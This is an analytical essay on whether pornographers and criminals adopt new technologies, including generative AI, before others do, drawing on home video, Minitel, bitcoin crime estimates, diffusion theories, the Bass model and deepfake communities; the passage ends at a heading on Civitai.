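# Who adopts new AI capabilities first, and whether early adoption can forecast harm

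## The claim that pornographers and criminals adopt first, and where it comes from

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or video on request. Developers sometimes release one with a new capability, meaning something that earlier systems could not do, or could not do cheaply, such as copying a person's voice from a short recording. A few people start using a new capability within days, most wait, and some never use it. Who starts early matters to developers, who can release a model to everyone at once or begin with a few selected users. If the first users regularly included people who later did harm, a developer might notice that group growing in time to hold back the next stage of the release.

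Many people think that pornographers are the first to adopt new technology, with fraudsters and spammers close behind, and that respectable businesses follow once these groups have cleared the way. The idea is much older than generative AI. In *Pornography Drives Technology*, Johnson (1996) argued that the makers of pornography had advanced one new medium after another, from movable type through photography and videotape to the Internet. He was writing against Internet censorship, and he used this history to argue that pornographers should be treated as explorers instead of pariahs.

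The claim has a strong form and a weak one. The strong form is that illicit users adopt a technology first and that what they do shows what will follow. The weak form is that some illicit users are among the first adopters. Writers mix the two. MediaPost's *Cat-Lovers, Porn Users, Crime-Doers*, a column about early users of AI, makes the weak claim when it cites Marc Goodman's book on future crime for the view that criminals are inevitably "among the first adopters" of emerging technologies. A few paragraphs later, the columnist makes the strong claim, telling readers to look to cats, porn and crime because "As they go, so goes the Internet".

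The weak form is probably true of almost any tool with a few thousand early users, since some of them will be criminals. Because it applies so widely, it is little help in decisions about a release, but the strong form would be very helpful if it were true.

### Terms

Some words need fixing before the history can test anything.

- Adoption is repeated use of a tool for a purpose. Someone who cooks in an air fryer every week has adopted it. Someone who read the reviews, or made chips in it once and put it in a cupboard, has not.
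- Early adopters are the people or groups who use a capability in the first months after they can get it, like the two households on a street with a video doorbell in the first winter that shops sold them.
- An adoption curve plots the number of users, or of uses, against time. Count the mobile phones in a school year by year and the line creeps along, shoots up, and flattens when nearly every pupil has one. That S shape is common.
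- Share is the fraction of all use that is of one kind, and count is the absolute number of such uses. If 10 of a café's 20 customers order tea in its first week, and 50 of 500 do so a year later, tea's share has fallen from a half to a tenth while its count has risen fivefold.
- Harmful use is use that injures or defrauds someone. A caller who poses as a pensioner's bank to empty the account makes harmful use of the telephone.
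- Lead time is the interval between a warning and the harm. A frost forecast at teatime lets a gardener cover the beans; one that arrives at midnight, with the gardener asleep, does not.

"Illicit" is also a loose word, and popular versions of the claim lump together at least four kinds of user. Makers and buyers of legal adult pornography use a technology sexually, but where the performers are consenting adults they harm nobody in the sense above. Hobbyists tinker for pleasure, and some of what they make is sexual. Spammers, who send unsolicited bulk advertising, are mostly a nuisance, though fraudsters use the same methods. The fourth kind is outright criminals. The MediaPost columnist treats as one trend the chatbots that answer paying fans on behalf of OnlyFans performers, fake sexual videos of real people made without their consent, and a theft of $25 million through a video call full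 of faked colleagues. The chatbots are a business between consenting adults, while the fake videos and the theft are harmful uses.

Nearly all of the history concerns commercial pornography, while the present worry is mostly about crime. We can learn very little about what a fraudster will do with a cloned voice from a finding about who bought videotapes in 1978.

### Home video

The usual example is the videocassette recorder. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 at $1,295, and JVC followed a year later with an incompatible format, VHS. Jonathan Coopersmith, a historian of technology at Texas A&M University, found that pornography did have an early lead. According to American Heritage's *When Sex Drives Technological Innovation*, which summarises his research, sexually explicit tapes reached the shops in 1977, a year before regular Hollywood releases, and made up more than half of all recorded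 tapes sold over the next few years. By the mid-1980s their share was under 25%.

Although pornography's share of the market fell from half to a quarter, the amount of it almost certainly grew a great deal, because about fifty times as many homes had video recorders. Fewer than 1% of American households owned one in 1979, a figure that Digital Trends takes from the journalist Patchen Barss. By 1986 half of households did, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Betamax Case*.

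Pornography's early share of "more than half" came partly from a lack of competition, and it reflects the film studios' caution as much as the pornographers' boldness. Fox (2017), summarising a book on the period, writes that for Betamax's first two years the only prerecorded tapes a customer could legally buy were pornography and films whose copyright had expired. Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976 instead of selling cassettes.

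The typical early adopter of home video used it to tape television, and prerecorded tapes were a sideline. In 1978, both sides in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* surveyed several hundred Betamax owners about how they used the machine, and the U.S. Supreme Court reported the results in its 1984 decision. In the studios' survey, 75.4% of owners used their machines at least half the time to record a programme and watch it later. In Sony's, 96% had recorded programmes they would otherwise have missed. The results are fairly trustworthy because the two sides wanted opposite verdicts and still found much the same thing.

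Barss argues that when very few households had a recorder, customers willing to pay high prices for explicit tapes kept the manufacturers in business. That may be right. Surveys of how people use a machine don't show why they bought it, and someone who mostly taped the news might have bought a $1,295 recorder to watch pornography. But even if these customers sustained the manufacturers, they may not have been the first to adopt the recorder.

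The best-known part of the story, that VHS beat the technically better Betamax because pornographers chose VHS, is folklore. Stanford University's project page *Pornography and Technology* repeats a version in which Betamax's owners refused to let pornographers use their tapes. The Independent's *An age-old trade at the cutting edge* goes further and credits pornographers with having "unerringly picked winning media", including VHS.

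The adult-film industry did not choose between VHS and Betamax. Someone from the trade, who was boasting at the time, told Computerwoche that his industry had put films on both formats. The Skeptic's *Adult movies were not the reason Betamax really lost the video wars* adds that Sony made the machines and blank tapes but published no films, and could not have kept pornography off Betamax even if it had wanted to. Barss, whose subject is pornography's influence on technology, investigated the story and also called it a myth.

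Recording time and price fit the dates and the surveys better than pornography does as an explanation for why VHS beat Betamax. A Betamax cassette held one hour, too short for a film or a football match, whereas a VHS cassette held two, and later four at lower quality. JVC licensed its design to any manufacturer that wanted it, and prices fell. According to Smithsonian magazine's *This Revolutionary but Largely Forgotten Video Recorder Debuted 50 Years Ago*, Betamax had the sharper picture but was heavier and more expensive. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) dates Beta's fall behind VHS to 1978. Most owners that year were using their machines to tape television, for which an extra hour of tape was very useful.

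In 2006, when Blu-ray and HD DVD were competing to replace the DVD, people in the trade forecast that pornographers would decide the winner. Their evidence was the myth that pornographers had caused Betamax's defeat.

### Minitel and the early web

Minitel was a French network of home terminals, widely used in the 1980s, that let people look up telephone numbers, buy things and exchange messages. Coopersmith, again as cited in American Heritage, says that between a third and a half of its early traffic was sexual, and that this traffic became less important as other uses grew. Greenspun (2018), in *Computers and Sex in the 1980s (Minitel)*, reproduces a passage from a 1987 French magazine that describes the users of sex chat as lonely or bored people taking on another identity for an hour.

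Traffic in hours measures how much people use a service, so someone who chats all evening adds far more to it than someone who looks up a plumber. A third to a half of traffic could therefore come from a much smaller fraction of users. Even at face value, the figure means that half or more of early Minitel traffic was for other things.

For the web, the evidence is instead examples of what pornographers built, with few numbers. American Heritage credits them with early online retailing, some of the systems that verify card payments, and investment in digital watermarks and live video. One firm, Virtual Dreams, reinvested half of its $700,000 monthly profit in its interactive technology. The publisher's description of Barss's *The Erotic Engine* claims that without pornography the Internet would have grown more slowly and online payment would still be primitive, but nobody can test that counterfactual.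 The examples suggest that pornographers were early to make money on the web, which is a narrower claim than that they were early to use it. In the MediaPost column itself, Ethan Zuckerman, a scholar of online activism, says that the first web existed so that physicists could share research papers.

Coopersmith's own view is more careful than the slogans attached to it. In *Pornography, videotape and the Internet*, Coopersmith (2000) gives pornography a significant role in spreading new media, because it gave people a reason to put up with high early prices, and adds that its importance changes as a technology matures and gets cheaper. Business Insider's *How porn has been secretly behind the rise of the internet* reprints a passage in which he complains that any other industry with this record would get public praise. Yet when American Heritage asked him why sex keeps turning up, he gave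 the weak form of the claim, that sex is one of the first things people do with each technology, and added, "Another is, they use it for religion."

### Bitcoin

Bitcoin, a digital currency that has run since 2009, is a rare case in which researchers have measured illegal use over time. They can do this because a public ledger, the blockchain, records every payment. The ledger lists addresses but no names, and one person may hold many addresses. But when several addresses jointly fund a payment, one person presumably controls them all, so researchers can group addresses into users.

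*Sex, drugs, and bitcoin* (Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš, 2019) starts with users whose illegal dealings were observable, mainly because police had seized their bitcoin or because they had traded with a known darknet marketplace, a hidden site that sells drugs and other illegal goods. This approach would miss most offenders, so the paper estimates the rest in two ways.

One method classifies users by whom they trade with. An algorithm sorts all users into two communities, so that the members of each trade disproportionately with one another, and the method treats the community around the known offenders as the illegal one. It can place a known offender in the legal community if nearly all of his trade is with its members.

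The other, detection-controlled estimation, comes from research on tax evasion and fraud, where investigators also see only the people who get caught. It fits two equations at once:

Y₁ = β₁x₁ + ε₁  (the user is mainly illegal if Y₁ > 0)

Y₂ = β₂x₂ + ε₂  (an illegal user gets detected if Y₂ > 0)

Here x₁ and x₂ are lists of facts about a user, β₁ and β₂ are the weights on those facts, and the ε terms stand for chance. A user appears in the sample of known offenders only if both Y₁ and Y₂ are above zero. The remaining users include both innocent people and uncaught offenders. To separate crime from detection, the economists needed facts that relate to only one of them. "Tumbling", which means swapping coins through a service that hides their trail, is a sign of illegal dealing, but it did not protect users from the seizures, because police took everything in a marketplace's accounts. Users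 who joined before the first seizure, in October 2013, were more likely to be detected. The fitting procedure then finds the weights that make the observed split between known offenders and everyone else most probable.

The community method classified 29% of users as involved in illegal activity and the equations classified 23%, for an average of 26%. Those users made 46% of transactions and accounted for 23% of the dollar value. Foley and colleagues are reassured by how closely the two methods agree. The agreement is some support for the estimates, but both methods start from the same known offenders, so a bias in that sample would affect both.

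The totals hide a large change over time. For much of the period from 2009 to 2017, the illegal share of transactions was between 60% and 80%. Then ordinary investors arrived, and between the start of 2016 and April 2017 the number of legal users rose from about 21 million to 77 million, while the number of illegal users rose from about 21 million to 27 million. The illegal share of users fell from half to roughly a quarter, which on its own would suggest that the problem was going away, but the number of illegal users had grown by almost 30%.

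Some of the drop also happened because illegal users, who had adopted bitcoin early, were moving to newer currencies, which a count of bitcoin payments would miss. In August 2016 AlphaBay, a large darknet marketplace, began to accept Monero, a currency that is harder to trace. Illegal users had been making about 217,000 bitcoin transactions a day, and afterwards they made about 90,000 fewer a day, relative to legal users.

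Strong growth in illegal use of bitcoin came three or four years before strong growth in legal use. This is the best historical evidence for the strong form of the claim, but it needs some qualification. Bitcoin had existed for two years when Silk Road, the first big darknet marketplace, opened in 2011. Yet the estimated illegal share is also high in 2009, when there was hardly anything illegal to buy. One likely reason is that the methods label each user once for the whole period, so a hobbyist who acquired coins in 2009 and bought drugs with them in 2012 counts as illegal from the beginning. Foley and colleagues dismiss the activity before mid-2011 as negligible, but the people using bitcoin then were its first adopters, and drug dealers were the first large group to follow them.

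The early illegal uses of bitcoin didn't predict the later legal ones either. Illegal users treated it as money, making many fairly small payments, often to the same counterparty, and keeping low balances. Many of the legal users who followed bought it as an investment. Someone extrapolating from the drug trade in 2013 would have forecast a payment system and missed the speculation. Illegal use also includes more than harmful use, since it covers drug sales between willing adults as well as theft and extortion.

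Later industry figures are far lower. In *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), the analytics firm Chainalysis put the illicit share of cryptocurrency volume at 0.61% for 2023 and 0.14% for 2024, and expected the 2024 figure to rise as it identified more illicit addresses. The *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) from TRM Labs, a rival firm, puts the share at 1.3% for 2024, about nine times Chainalysis's figure, and 1.2% for 2025.

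The growth of mainstream use explains only part of this, because low figures exist for the early years too. *Bitcoin Laundering* (2018), a study of flows between 2013 and 2016, identified less than 1% of the transactions entering currency-conversion services as illicit, at a time when Foley and colleagues classify most bitcoin transactions as illegal. The two findings can both be right because they cover different sets of transactions.

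The estimates have different numerators. The industry firms count money that reaches addresses they have tied to a known offender, and TRM Labs calls its total a floor. It leaves out unidentified addresses, the laundering of illicit proceeds, and crimes paid for in ordinary money that the criminal later converts to cryptocurrency. Foley and colleagues tried to estimate the unidentified part, and arrived at about four times as many illegal users as they could observe. The denominators differ even more. Foley and colleagues wanted to study payments for goods and services, so they excluded transfers to and from exchanges, the businesses where people trade bitcoin for other currencies. Suppose that 46 of every 100 payments are illegal, and that for every 100 payments there are 400 transfers to and from exchanges. Including those transfers lowers the illegal share to 9%, even though the number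 of illegal payments is the same. The industry percentages are also shares of value, so they should be compared with the 23%, not with the 46% in the headlines, which is a share of transactions. A criminal who hides one payment by passing it through a series of new addresses can also inflate a count of transactions.

The measured amount of illicit money can jump for reasons that have little to do with adoption. TRM Labs reports that it rose from $64.5 billion in 2024 to a record $158 billion in 2025, even as its share of the total slipped. Much of the rise came from new government sanctions on large Russian-linked networks and from better tracing of addresses belonging to parties already under sanctions.

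### The technologies nobody remembers

Besides having similar early users, home video, Minitel, the web and bitcoin all caught on, at least for a while. People chose them as examples because they caught on, which makes them poor evidence for a forecast.

To use pornographers' early adoption as a forecast, we need to know how often the media they adopted early went on to succeed, which means counting the failures as well as the successes. Suppose pornographers try all of 100 new media, and 20 succeed. A historian who looks back at only those 20 will find that pornographers were there early every time. But an investor who had followed the pornographers would have backed 80 failures, and done no better than one who backed everything. Pornographers also sold tapes for Betamax, which lost to VHS, but the people who told the story remembered only the VHS tapes.

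A second set of cases does not support the claim because other people adopted the technology first. The Internet History Podcast accepts that pornography helped to sell the video recorder but gives it almost no role in the development of computing. Armies, universities and large firms used computers for decades before there was any money in putting pornography on them. Printing belongs in this set too, although it is usually cited in support of the claim. American Heritage's early example of a pornographer in print, Pietro Aretino, was making his living in the early 1500s, half a century after Gutenberg.

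Stories about criminals have the same weakness. People remember the drug dealer with a pager because it made a good story, but nobody kept a list of the gadgets that dealers tried and abandoned, or of the doctors who also carried pagers. Deepfakes, the face-swapped videos that became notorious as pornography in 2017, are now the standard example from AI, and people picked that example after the fact too. A fair test would start with a list of new tools made before anyone knew which would matter, and would count all the early users of each one, including those whose uses weren't newsworthy.

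## Why a group would adopt a new tool early or late

Whoever runs such a test should first write down which groups they expect to adopt early, and why. They can draw on several theories: the best known began with studies of farmers adopting new seed, a more recent one treats online crime as a kind of small business, and another, from marketing, is an equation for how fast a product spreads. These theories differ on who adopts first, so evidence can favour one over another.

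### Rogers's adopters

Everett Rogers, a rural sociologist, published *Diffusion of Innovations* in 1962. By diffusion he meant the spread of a new idea or tool, over time, among people who communicate with one another. He divided adopters into five categories by when they start. In a village of 200 farmers, the first five to plant a new seed (2.5%) are the innovators. The next 27 (13.5%) are the early adopters, whose opinion their neighbours respect. The next 68 (34%) are the early majority, and the 68 after them (34%) are the late majority, who are more sceptical. The last 32 (16%) are the laggards, who distrust anything that upsets their routine.

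Rogers set the percentages by convention. He treated the dates when people adopt an innovation as a bell curve and divided it at whole standard deviations from the average, so the first 2.5% of adopters are always the "innovators". His "early adopters" exclude this group, though most people would call them early adopters too.

Rogers pooled hundreds of studies to find out who usually adopts an innovation first. Age made little consistent difference, but about two-thirds of the studies of social status found that higher-status people adopted earlier. Early adopters also had more schooling, larger farms and more contacts elsewhere. In some Colombian villages, the innovators averaged 30 trips a year to a city, compared with 0.3 for the laggards. Rogers's explanation was partly financial. The first to adopt a successful innovation make the most from it, but some innovations fail, and a rich farmer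 can absorb the loss. As a result, the people who most need a new tool are often the last to adopt it.

If richer groups also adopt AI earlier, a large bank should be ahead of a small-time fraudster. The anthropologist Frank Cancian questioned part of this pattern in 1967. He agreed that the richest farmers adopted first and the poorest last, but argued that while an innovation was still uncertain, the fairly poor would adopt before the fairly rich because they had less to lose. He expected the fairly rich to overtake them by the time about half the village had adopted.

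Cancian tested the idea on data from more than 6,000 farmers. The fairly poor led in 23 of 49 data sets, about what chance would produce. The idea held up better in developing countries, where they led in 17 of 26. A spammer with no reputation to protect is a little like Cancian's fairly poor farmer, but Cancian ranked people against their own neighbours, and spammers and banks don't share a community in which they could be ranked that way.

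### Five attributes, five users

Rogers's theory also covers the innovation itself. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, apply it to cybercrime and list the five attributes that matter:

- relative advantage: how much better the tool seems than what people use now
- compatibility: how well it fits their needs and values
- complexity: how hard it is to understand and use
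- trialability: whether they can experiment with it before committing themselves
- observability: whether other people can see the results

Adoption depends on how potential users perceive these attributes, and their perceptions may be wrong. *Understanding Diffusion of Innovations*, a short guide to the theory, repeats Rogers's estimate that the five attributes determine between 49% and 87% of the variation in the adoption of new products. That estimate concerns why some products spread and others do not. To forecast who will adopt a single product first, we need to know how each group perceives it.

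Suppose a new program writes text and computer code and draws pictures. It is cheap, and it gets one item in five wrong.

Hobbyists have the least reason to wait. They can try a new tool right away, they enjoy even the ridiculous pictures it makes, and they may prefer a complicated program to a simple one. They also post what they make, so other hobbyists see the results within hours.

A maker of legal adult pictures can spot and discard the bad fifth of generated images at a glance. She sells new material, and she will know within days whether customers pay for it. The tool's compatibility with her business is less certain, because some customers are paying for contact with a real performer, and the sites and card companies she depends on may refuse artificial images.

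The program's errors hardly matter to a spammer. If he sends a million messages and 200,000 are nonsense, he still has 800,000 good ones. But he may not gain much from the program, because he can already copy one message a million times for free. The program becomes attractive to him once spam filters can recognise that message, because it can word each copy differently.

One mistake in malware, meaning software that damages or takes over other people's computers, may stop the whole program or set off the victim's antivirus software. Malware writers with the skill to find the mistake could have written the code themselves. Trying the program on a real target may alert the defenders. Malware writers also can't learn much from their rivals, who have good reason to hide what works.

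The bank might gain more than any of them, because it employs thousands of people to write letters. But it cannot send wrong information to a fifth of its customers, and the program has to work with computer systems that may be decades old. The bank will probably start by using the program for internal drafts that an employee checks. A clerk may be using it on his own phone long before the bank officially adopts it.

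These attributes predict that the hobbyist would adopt first, the pornographer soon after, the spammer next if filters are giving him trouble, and the bank and the malware author last. This order differs from a ranking by wealth, and it mixes legal users with criminals. It also depends on the error rate. If the program made only one mistake in a thousand, the bank and the malware author would lose their main objection, while the spammer would gain almost nothing. Users who don't mind errors should therefore have a shorter early lead, if any, when a tool is reliable from the start.

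The weakness of the exercise is that nobody knows how much weight each attribute deserves. Someone who already knew how quickly spammers had adopted the tool could cite their free template to explain a delay or the filters to explain speed.

### Lead users

Eric von Hippel, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced the idea of lead users in 1986 to help manufacturers find out what to make next. He defined lead users as those who have a need that many other people will have later, and who stand to benefit greatly from meeting it now. Because no shop sells the solution yet, lead users often build it themselves. For example, a cyclist who races down mountains might weld himself a stronger frame years before any factory offers one.

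The idea is the best theoretical support for the strong form of the claim about pornographers and criminals, because it explains how a few unusual users could show what everyone else will do. Hobbyists who make their own adapters (small add-on files that steer an image model towards a subject or style) are a good example, since many other people may also want pictures in a consistent style.

A fraudster who wants to sound like a particular pensioner's grandson meets only half of the definition of a lead user. He would benefit greatly, but most people will never need to impersonate somebody's grandson. The buyers of explicit videotapes were closer to lead users, since half of America turned out to want to choose a film and watch it at home. So before treating an early group as a guide to the future, we should ask whether others will come to share its need, regardless of how disreputable the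 group is.

### What hurries criminals and what holds them back

Illicit users have some advantages that have little to do with the tool. A fraudster can start immediately, whereas a bank employee with a good idea first needs the agreement of a manager, a lawyer and the security department. The fraudster also keeps whatever the new method brings in, while a clerk who saves the bank an hour gets the same salary as before. Someone who makes sexual pictures for his own pleasure gets his reward at once.

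Most online crime needs very little technology. *A “sophisticated attack”?* (Collier and Clayton, 2022) describes a 17-year-old in Lincolnshire who copied the website of a gift-voucher company, bought Google advertisements so that his version appeared above the real one, and took £6,000 in a week. The police later found that his 197 PayPal accounts had received £323,000. The police called the fraud sophisticated, but Collier and Clayton call it run-of-the-mill. The teenagers who broke into the British internet provider TalkTalk in 2015 used a method that had been around since before they were born.

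Criminals who can still make money with existing methods have little need for new ones. Collier and Clayton argue that the weaknesses cybercrime depends on had changed little in a decade, and that very few offenders have the skill to invent new attacks. Their paper predates ChatGPT, so it is evidence about criminals' habits, not about AI.

Collier and Clayton's paper also gives a reason to be careful with reports of criminal pioneers. Attackers, victims, police and security companies all benefit from calling a crime advanced. It makes the attacker look clever and the victim look blameless, helps the police explain why the case was hard, and helps security companies sell products. The share of frauds that American judges treated as sophisticated rose from 2.9% in 2005 to 11.7% in 2013. A legal scholar they cite thinks the standard for sophistication fell as technology made once-difficult methods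 easy.

Criminals also have difficulty funding new ideas, because they cannot turn to investors and have to pay for development out of profits. Researchers writing on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper compare this to running a technology start-up with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) add that no institution protects a young criminal venture from its competitors, and that the police remove some of the talent. They conclude that real innovations are extremely rare among criminals and take a long time to mature.

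This argument better explains why criminals don't invent tools than why they wouldn't buy them. A fraudster doesn't need a laboratory to use a $20-a-month chatbot. Hughes and colleagues accept this distinction, describing criminals as poor at research but good at adapting products that legitimate companies have developed and finding ways to make money from them.

Distrust affects buying as well as inventing. Someone who buys a criminal AI tool from a stranger cannot complain to anyone if it doesn't work, and the tool may be a police trap or secretly send the seller everything he steals. If he uses a legitimate service instead, the company gets a record of his requests, which the police may obtain. Dupont and colleagues propose the term "change retardants" for such obstacles, which also include rumours, contradictory information and well-publicised failures. Research in Rogers's tradition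 had paid less attention to these obstacles because it mostly studied how to speed up adoption.

Distrust alone cannot decide whether criminals adopt a tool, though. Lusthaus (2025) describes cybercrime as an industry with programmers, managers and something close to firms. He cites DarkSide and REvil, the groups behind the 2021 ransomware attacks on Colonial Pipeline and Kaseya, as examples of successful large-scale cooperation. Criminals who cannot trust one another can therefore presumably learn to share a chatbot, though perhaps not in its first months.

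Malware authors also face a serious risk of arrest, while hobbyists and makers of legal pornography face none, which is one more reason to expect "illicit users" to adopt a new tool at different times.

### Six stages of a criminal innovation

Adopting a tool is only the first step in building a criminal business. In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021) treat cybercriminals as entrepreneurs and ask what a new crime needs to grow. Hughes and colleagues arrange the six parts of that paper's framework as stages on a curve and use them to study AI. An imaginary fraud, in which a caller copies a grandson's voice and begs for bail money, shows how the stages work.

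1. Preconditions make the crime possible. Here they are cheap voice copying, recordings of young people on social media, and grandparents with telephones.
2. Barriers to entry keep most people out. The caller has to work the software, find out who is related to whom, and sound convincing.
3. Pathways to scale turn one successful call into thousands. He might hire other callers, or automate the conversation.
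4. Bottlenecks get in the way of that growth. Stolen money has to go somewhere, and each bank account that receives it may last only a few days before the bank closes it.
5. Defenders must be absent or ineffective. If banks hold large transfers for a day and ring the customer, many of the thefts fail.
6. Saturation sets a limit. Rival gangs ring the same grandparents, families agree on a password, and each call earns less.

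The framework separates early use of a capability from growth in harm. Better voice copying helps with stages 1 and 2 but not with the bank accounts in stage 4. If a shortage of accounts already limited how much the gang could steal, it could adopt the software on the day of its release and steal no more than before. Hughes and colleagues say that the dull work of administration, moving money and dealing with customers often stops a criminal business from growing. A tool that handled this work might therefore increase harm more than a cleverer way to attack.

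It is a checklist without numbers. This makes it easy to apply after the fact, because any crime that failed to spread must have met some bottleneck. To forecast with it, an analyst would have to name the bottleneck beforehand and say which new capability would remove it.

### The Bass model

Numbers come from marketing. In 1969 Frank Bass published an equation for forecasting the sales of new household goods:

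dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the fraction of a group's potential users who have adopted by time t, 1 − F is the fraction who have not, and dF/dt is how fast F is rising. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which people start independently of existing users, for example after reading an advertisement. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures the influence of existing users. In the equation, q is multiplied by F because there are more people to copy as a tool spreads.

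Suppose p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, with time measured in quarters of a year. At launch, nobody has adopted (F = 0), and the group gains users at a rate of 5% of its members a quarter. When half have adopted, the rate among the rest is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30, and since only half are left, the group gains 15% of its members a quarter. At 90%, the remaining people have many users to copy, but so few of them are left that the gain falls back to 5%. Adoption therefore starts slowly, speeds up and slows again, which produces the S-shaped curve.

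Starting from no users, the equation has an exact solution:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

Suppose a new capability has one million potential illicit users, with p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, and a hundred million potential legitimate users, with p = 0.002 and the same q. The legitimate users are as ready to copy one another as the illicit users are, but much slower to start on their own. These numbers are invented.

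| Quarters since launch | Illicit users (millions) | Legitimate users (millions) | Illicit share of all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 19% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 2.5 | 14% |
| 8 | 0.88 | 17.8 | 5% |
| 12 | 0.99 | 62.2 | 1.6% |

Between the fourth and eighth quarters, the illicit share falls by two-thirds while the number of illicit users doubles. Bitcoin showed the same pattern, but less sharply.

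After a year, 42% of the illicit group has adopted the tool, against 2.5% of the legitimate group. Yet most users are legitimate from the first day, because 0.2% of the legitimate group's 100 million members is 200,000 people a quarter, while 5% of the illicit group's one million is only 50,000. "Criminals adopt first" can thus be true of the rate at which criminals take up a tool even when most of its early users are legitimate.

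If the illicit group is instead slow, with p = 0.0002, and everything else is unchanged, it has about 2,600 users after four quarters, or 0.1% of the total. After sixteen quarters it has about 540,000, and its share has risen to 0.6%. The first year looks almost free of misuse, and nearly all of the illicit growth comes later.

The equation leaves out much of what a developer would need to know. It doesn't account for moderation. If a platform banned 100,000 illicit users, its own curve would fall whether they had given up or moved elsewhere. The same ambiguity arises when users move without being banned, as when bitcoin's illegal users began moving to Monero. The model also counts every user equally, although some do far more harm than others. If each illicit user in the example injured one person per quarter at the end of the first year and three at the end of the second, the number of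 injuries would rise about sixfold while the illicit share fell.

A further assumption is that every potential user eventually adopts the tool and keeps using it, which is unlikely of people who are trying out a fraud. Another is that each group copies only its own members, although a fraudster can easily learn from a hobbyist's tutorial.

### What to look for

If Rogers's findings about farmers carry over to AI, people who use a new capability in its first weeks will be richer, better educated and better connected than those who follow, and large organisations will adopt it before petty criminals do. On Cancian's view, small operators with little to lose should at first adopt earlier than Rogers's findings suggest, and their larger rivals should overtake them as the uncertainty fades.

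An explanation based on the tool's attributes suggests a different order, in which hobbyists and pornographers adopt early and malware authors adopt late. Two findings would count against this explanation: malware authors being among the first regular users of a program that made frequent mistakes, or spammers quickly adopting a new writing tool while their old messages were still getting through.

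Von Hippel's idea is more about what people do with a capability than when they adopt it. If early users are lead users, the things they build for themselves should later reappear as ordinary products. Bitcoin counts against this, since its early illegal uses were a poor guide to its later legal ones.

The six-stage framework predicts that criminals will try many experiments and that very few will grow. Growth should come mostly in schemes that were already large, because their operators have found ways to move money and avoid defenders. An entirely new type of crime that spread widely within months of a capability's release would be hard to reconcile with the framework.

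To apply the Bass model, we need both the share of users who are illicit and their number. If illicit users adopt faster than everyone else, their share should start high and fall while their number rises. If they adopt at the same pace, their share should stay flat, and if they adopt later, it should start low and rise. A falling share is weaker evidence of early adoption when the platform has been banning illicit users, because bans would also lower it.

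## What image-sharing platforms and deepfake forums show

Image generation offers two tests of these predictions. Face-swapping programs reached hobbyists in 2017 and spread from the start as a way to make pornography of people without their consent. Programs that generate images from text spread first among artists and software enthusiasts, in 2021 and 2022, and sexual images came to make up most of what people shared only later.

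### Face-swapping

In December 2017, members of the Reddit group r/deepfakes were using a face-swapping program to make fake nude pictures of famous women. The group had more than 90,000 subscribers. Reddit banned it in February 2018 after public pressure, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that a site called MrDeepFakes opened a week later, and many of the group's members moved there.

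Few of the 90,000 subscribers can have adopted face-swapping, because the programs of the time took considerable skill. Most probably came to look. When Catherine Han and colleagues later studied MrDeepFakes, which described itself as the largest deepfake community, they found only 1,880 people who had posted pictures or videos there.

In 2019 Deeptrace, a deepfake-detection company, reported that 96% of deepfakes online were pornographic. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, cite this figure alongside one from Home Security Heroes, a consumer website, which found that 98% of deepfake videos in 2023 were pornographic and that 99% of the victims were women. On these figures, pornography's share of deepfakes did not fall as more people learned to make them, whereas its share of videotapes halved within a few years.

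Both percentages depend on where researchers looked. Pornographic sites collect and label deepfakes, which makes them easy to count, while a face swap in a comedy clip is unlabelled and hard to find among millions of other videos. But only a very large bias would change the conclusion. Deeptrace would have had to miss 23 non-pornographic deepfakes for every non-pornographic one it found for the true pornographic share in 2019 to have been half.

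Face-swapping fits the claim that sexual users come first, but the early users on Reddit were mostly amateurs, not the professional pornographers of the older stories. Makers on MrDeepFakes began selling custom videos only later. Unlike the tapes of 1977, the Reddit users' pictures were harmful from the first weeks.

MrDeepFakes closed in early May 2025, after a company it depended on withdrew its service. A week earlier the U.S. House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-made. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied whether these events reduced the number of fakes or moved them elsewhere. They estimated how many fakes three other sites would each have received without these events, based on activity in sections for other kinds of pornography that had followed a similar trend until then.

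On one unnamed forum, people posted on average 737 more items a week than forecast, and 111 more newcomers a week joined in. On a request board at 4chan, an anonymous forum, there were about 3,300 extra posts a week. Not all of this increase was migration from MrDeepFakes. Activity on the unnamed forum began to diverge from its forecast in March, before either event, and 4chan had just come back from an 11-day outage. Still, anyone who had measured deepfakes by activity on MrDeepFakes would have seen them stop in a month when they were increasing elsewhere.

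### Pictures from text

In early 2021 OpenAI presented DALL·E, a system that generated pictures from written descriptions. The company did not release the system, but it published one component, which could judge how well a picture matched a phrase. Enthusiasts built their own picture generators around this component and shared them on social media and Discord, a chat service. Wagner and Cetinic describe these communities as collaborative and mainly interested in art.

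That description comes from research into the communities themselves and doesn't include a count of images. People who made explicit pictures in 2021 had good reason not to post them in a group of artists, so the share of sexual images may have been higher than it looked. But no community like r/deepfakes seems to have formed around these early generators.

The two capabilities probably drew different people because they do different things. A face-swapping program only swaps faces, and few people have an innocent reason to put a particular woman's face on another woman's body. People also already wanted fake nudes, and had made them in darkrooms and later with photo-editing software. A program that can draw anything is of some use to everyone who wants a picture. If this is right, a forecaster would learn more from asking what a tool is good for than from any general rule about who adopts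 first.

In August 2022 a group of developers released Stable Diffusion, which made much better pictures. It was an open-weight model, so anyone could download its trained parameters and run it without the developers' supervision. Three months later Civitai opened, a site where people post AI-made pictures and share the models and adapters that produced them. It became the largest site of its kind, and its dated public records let researchers follow its users almost from the first day.

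### The rising sexual share on Civitai

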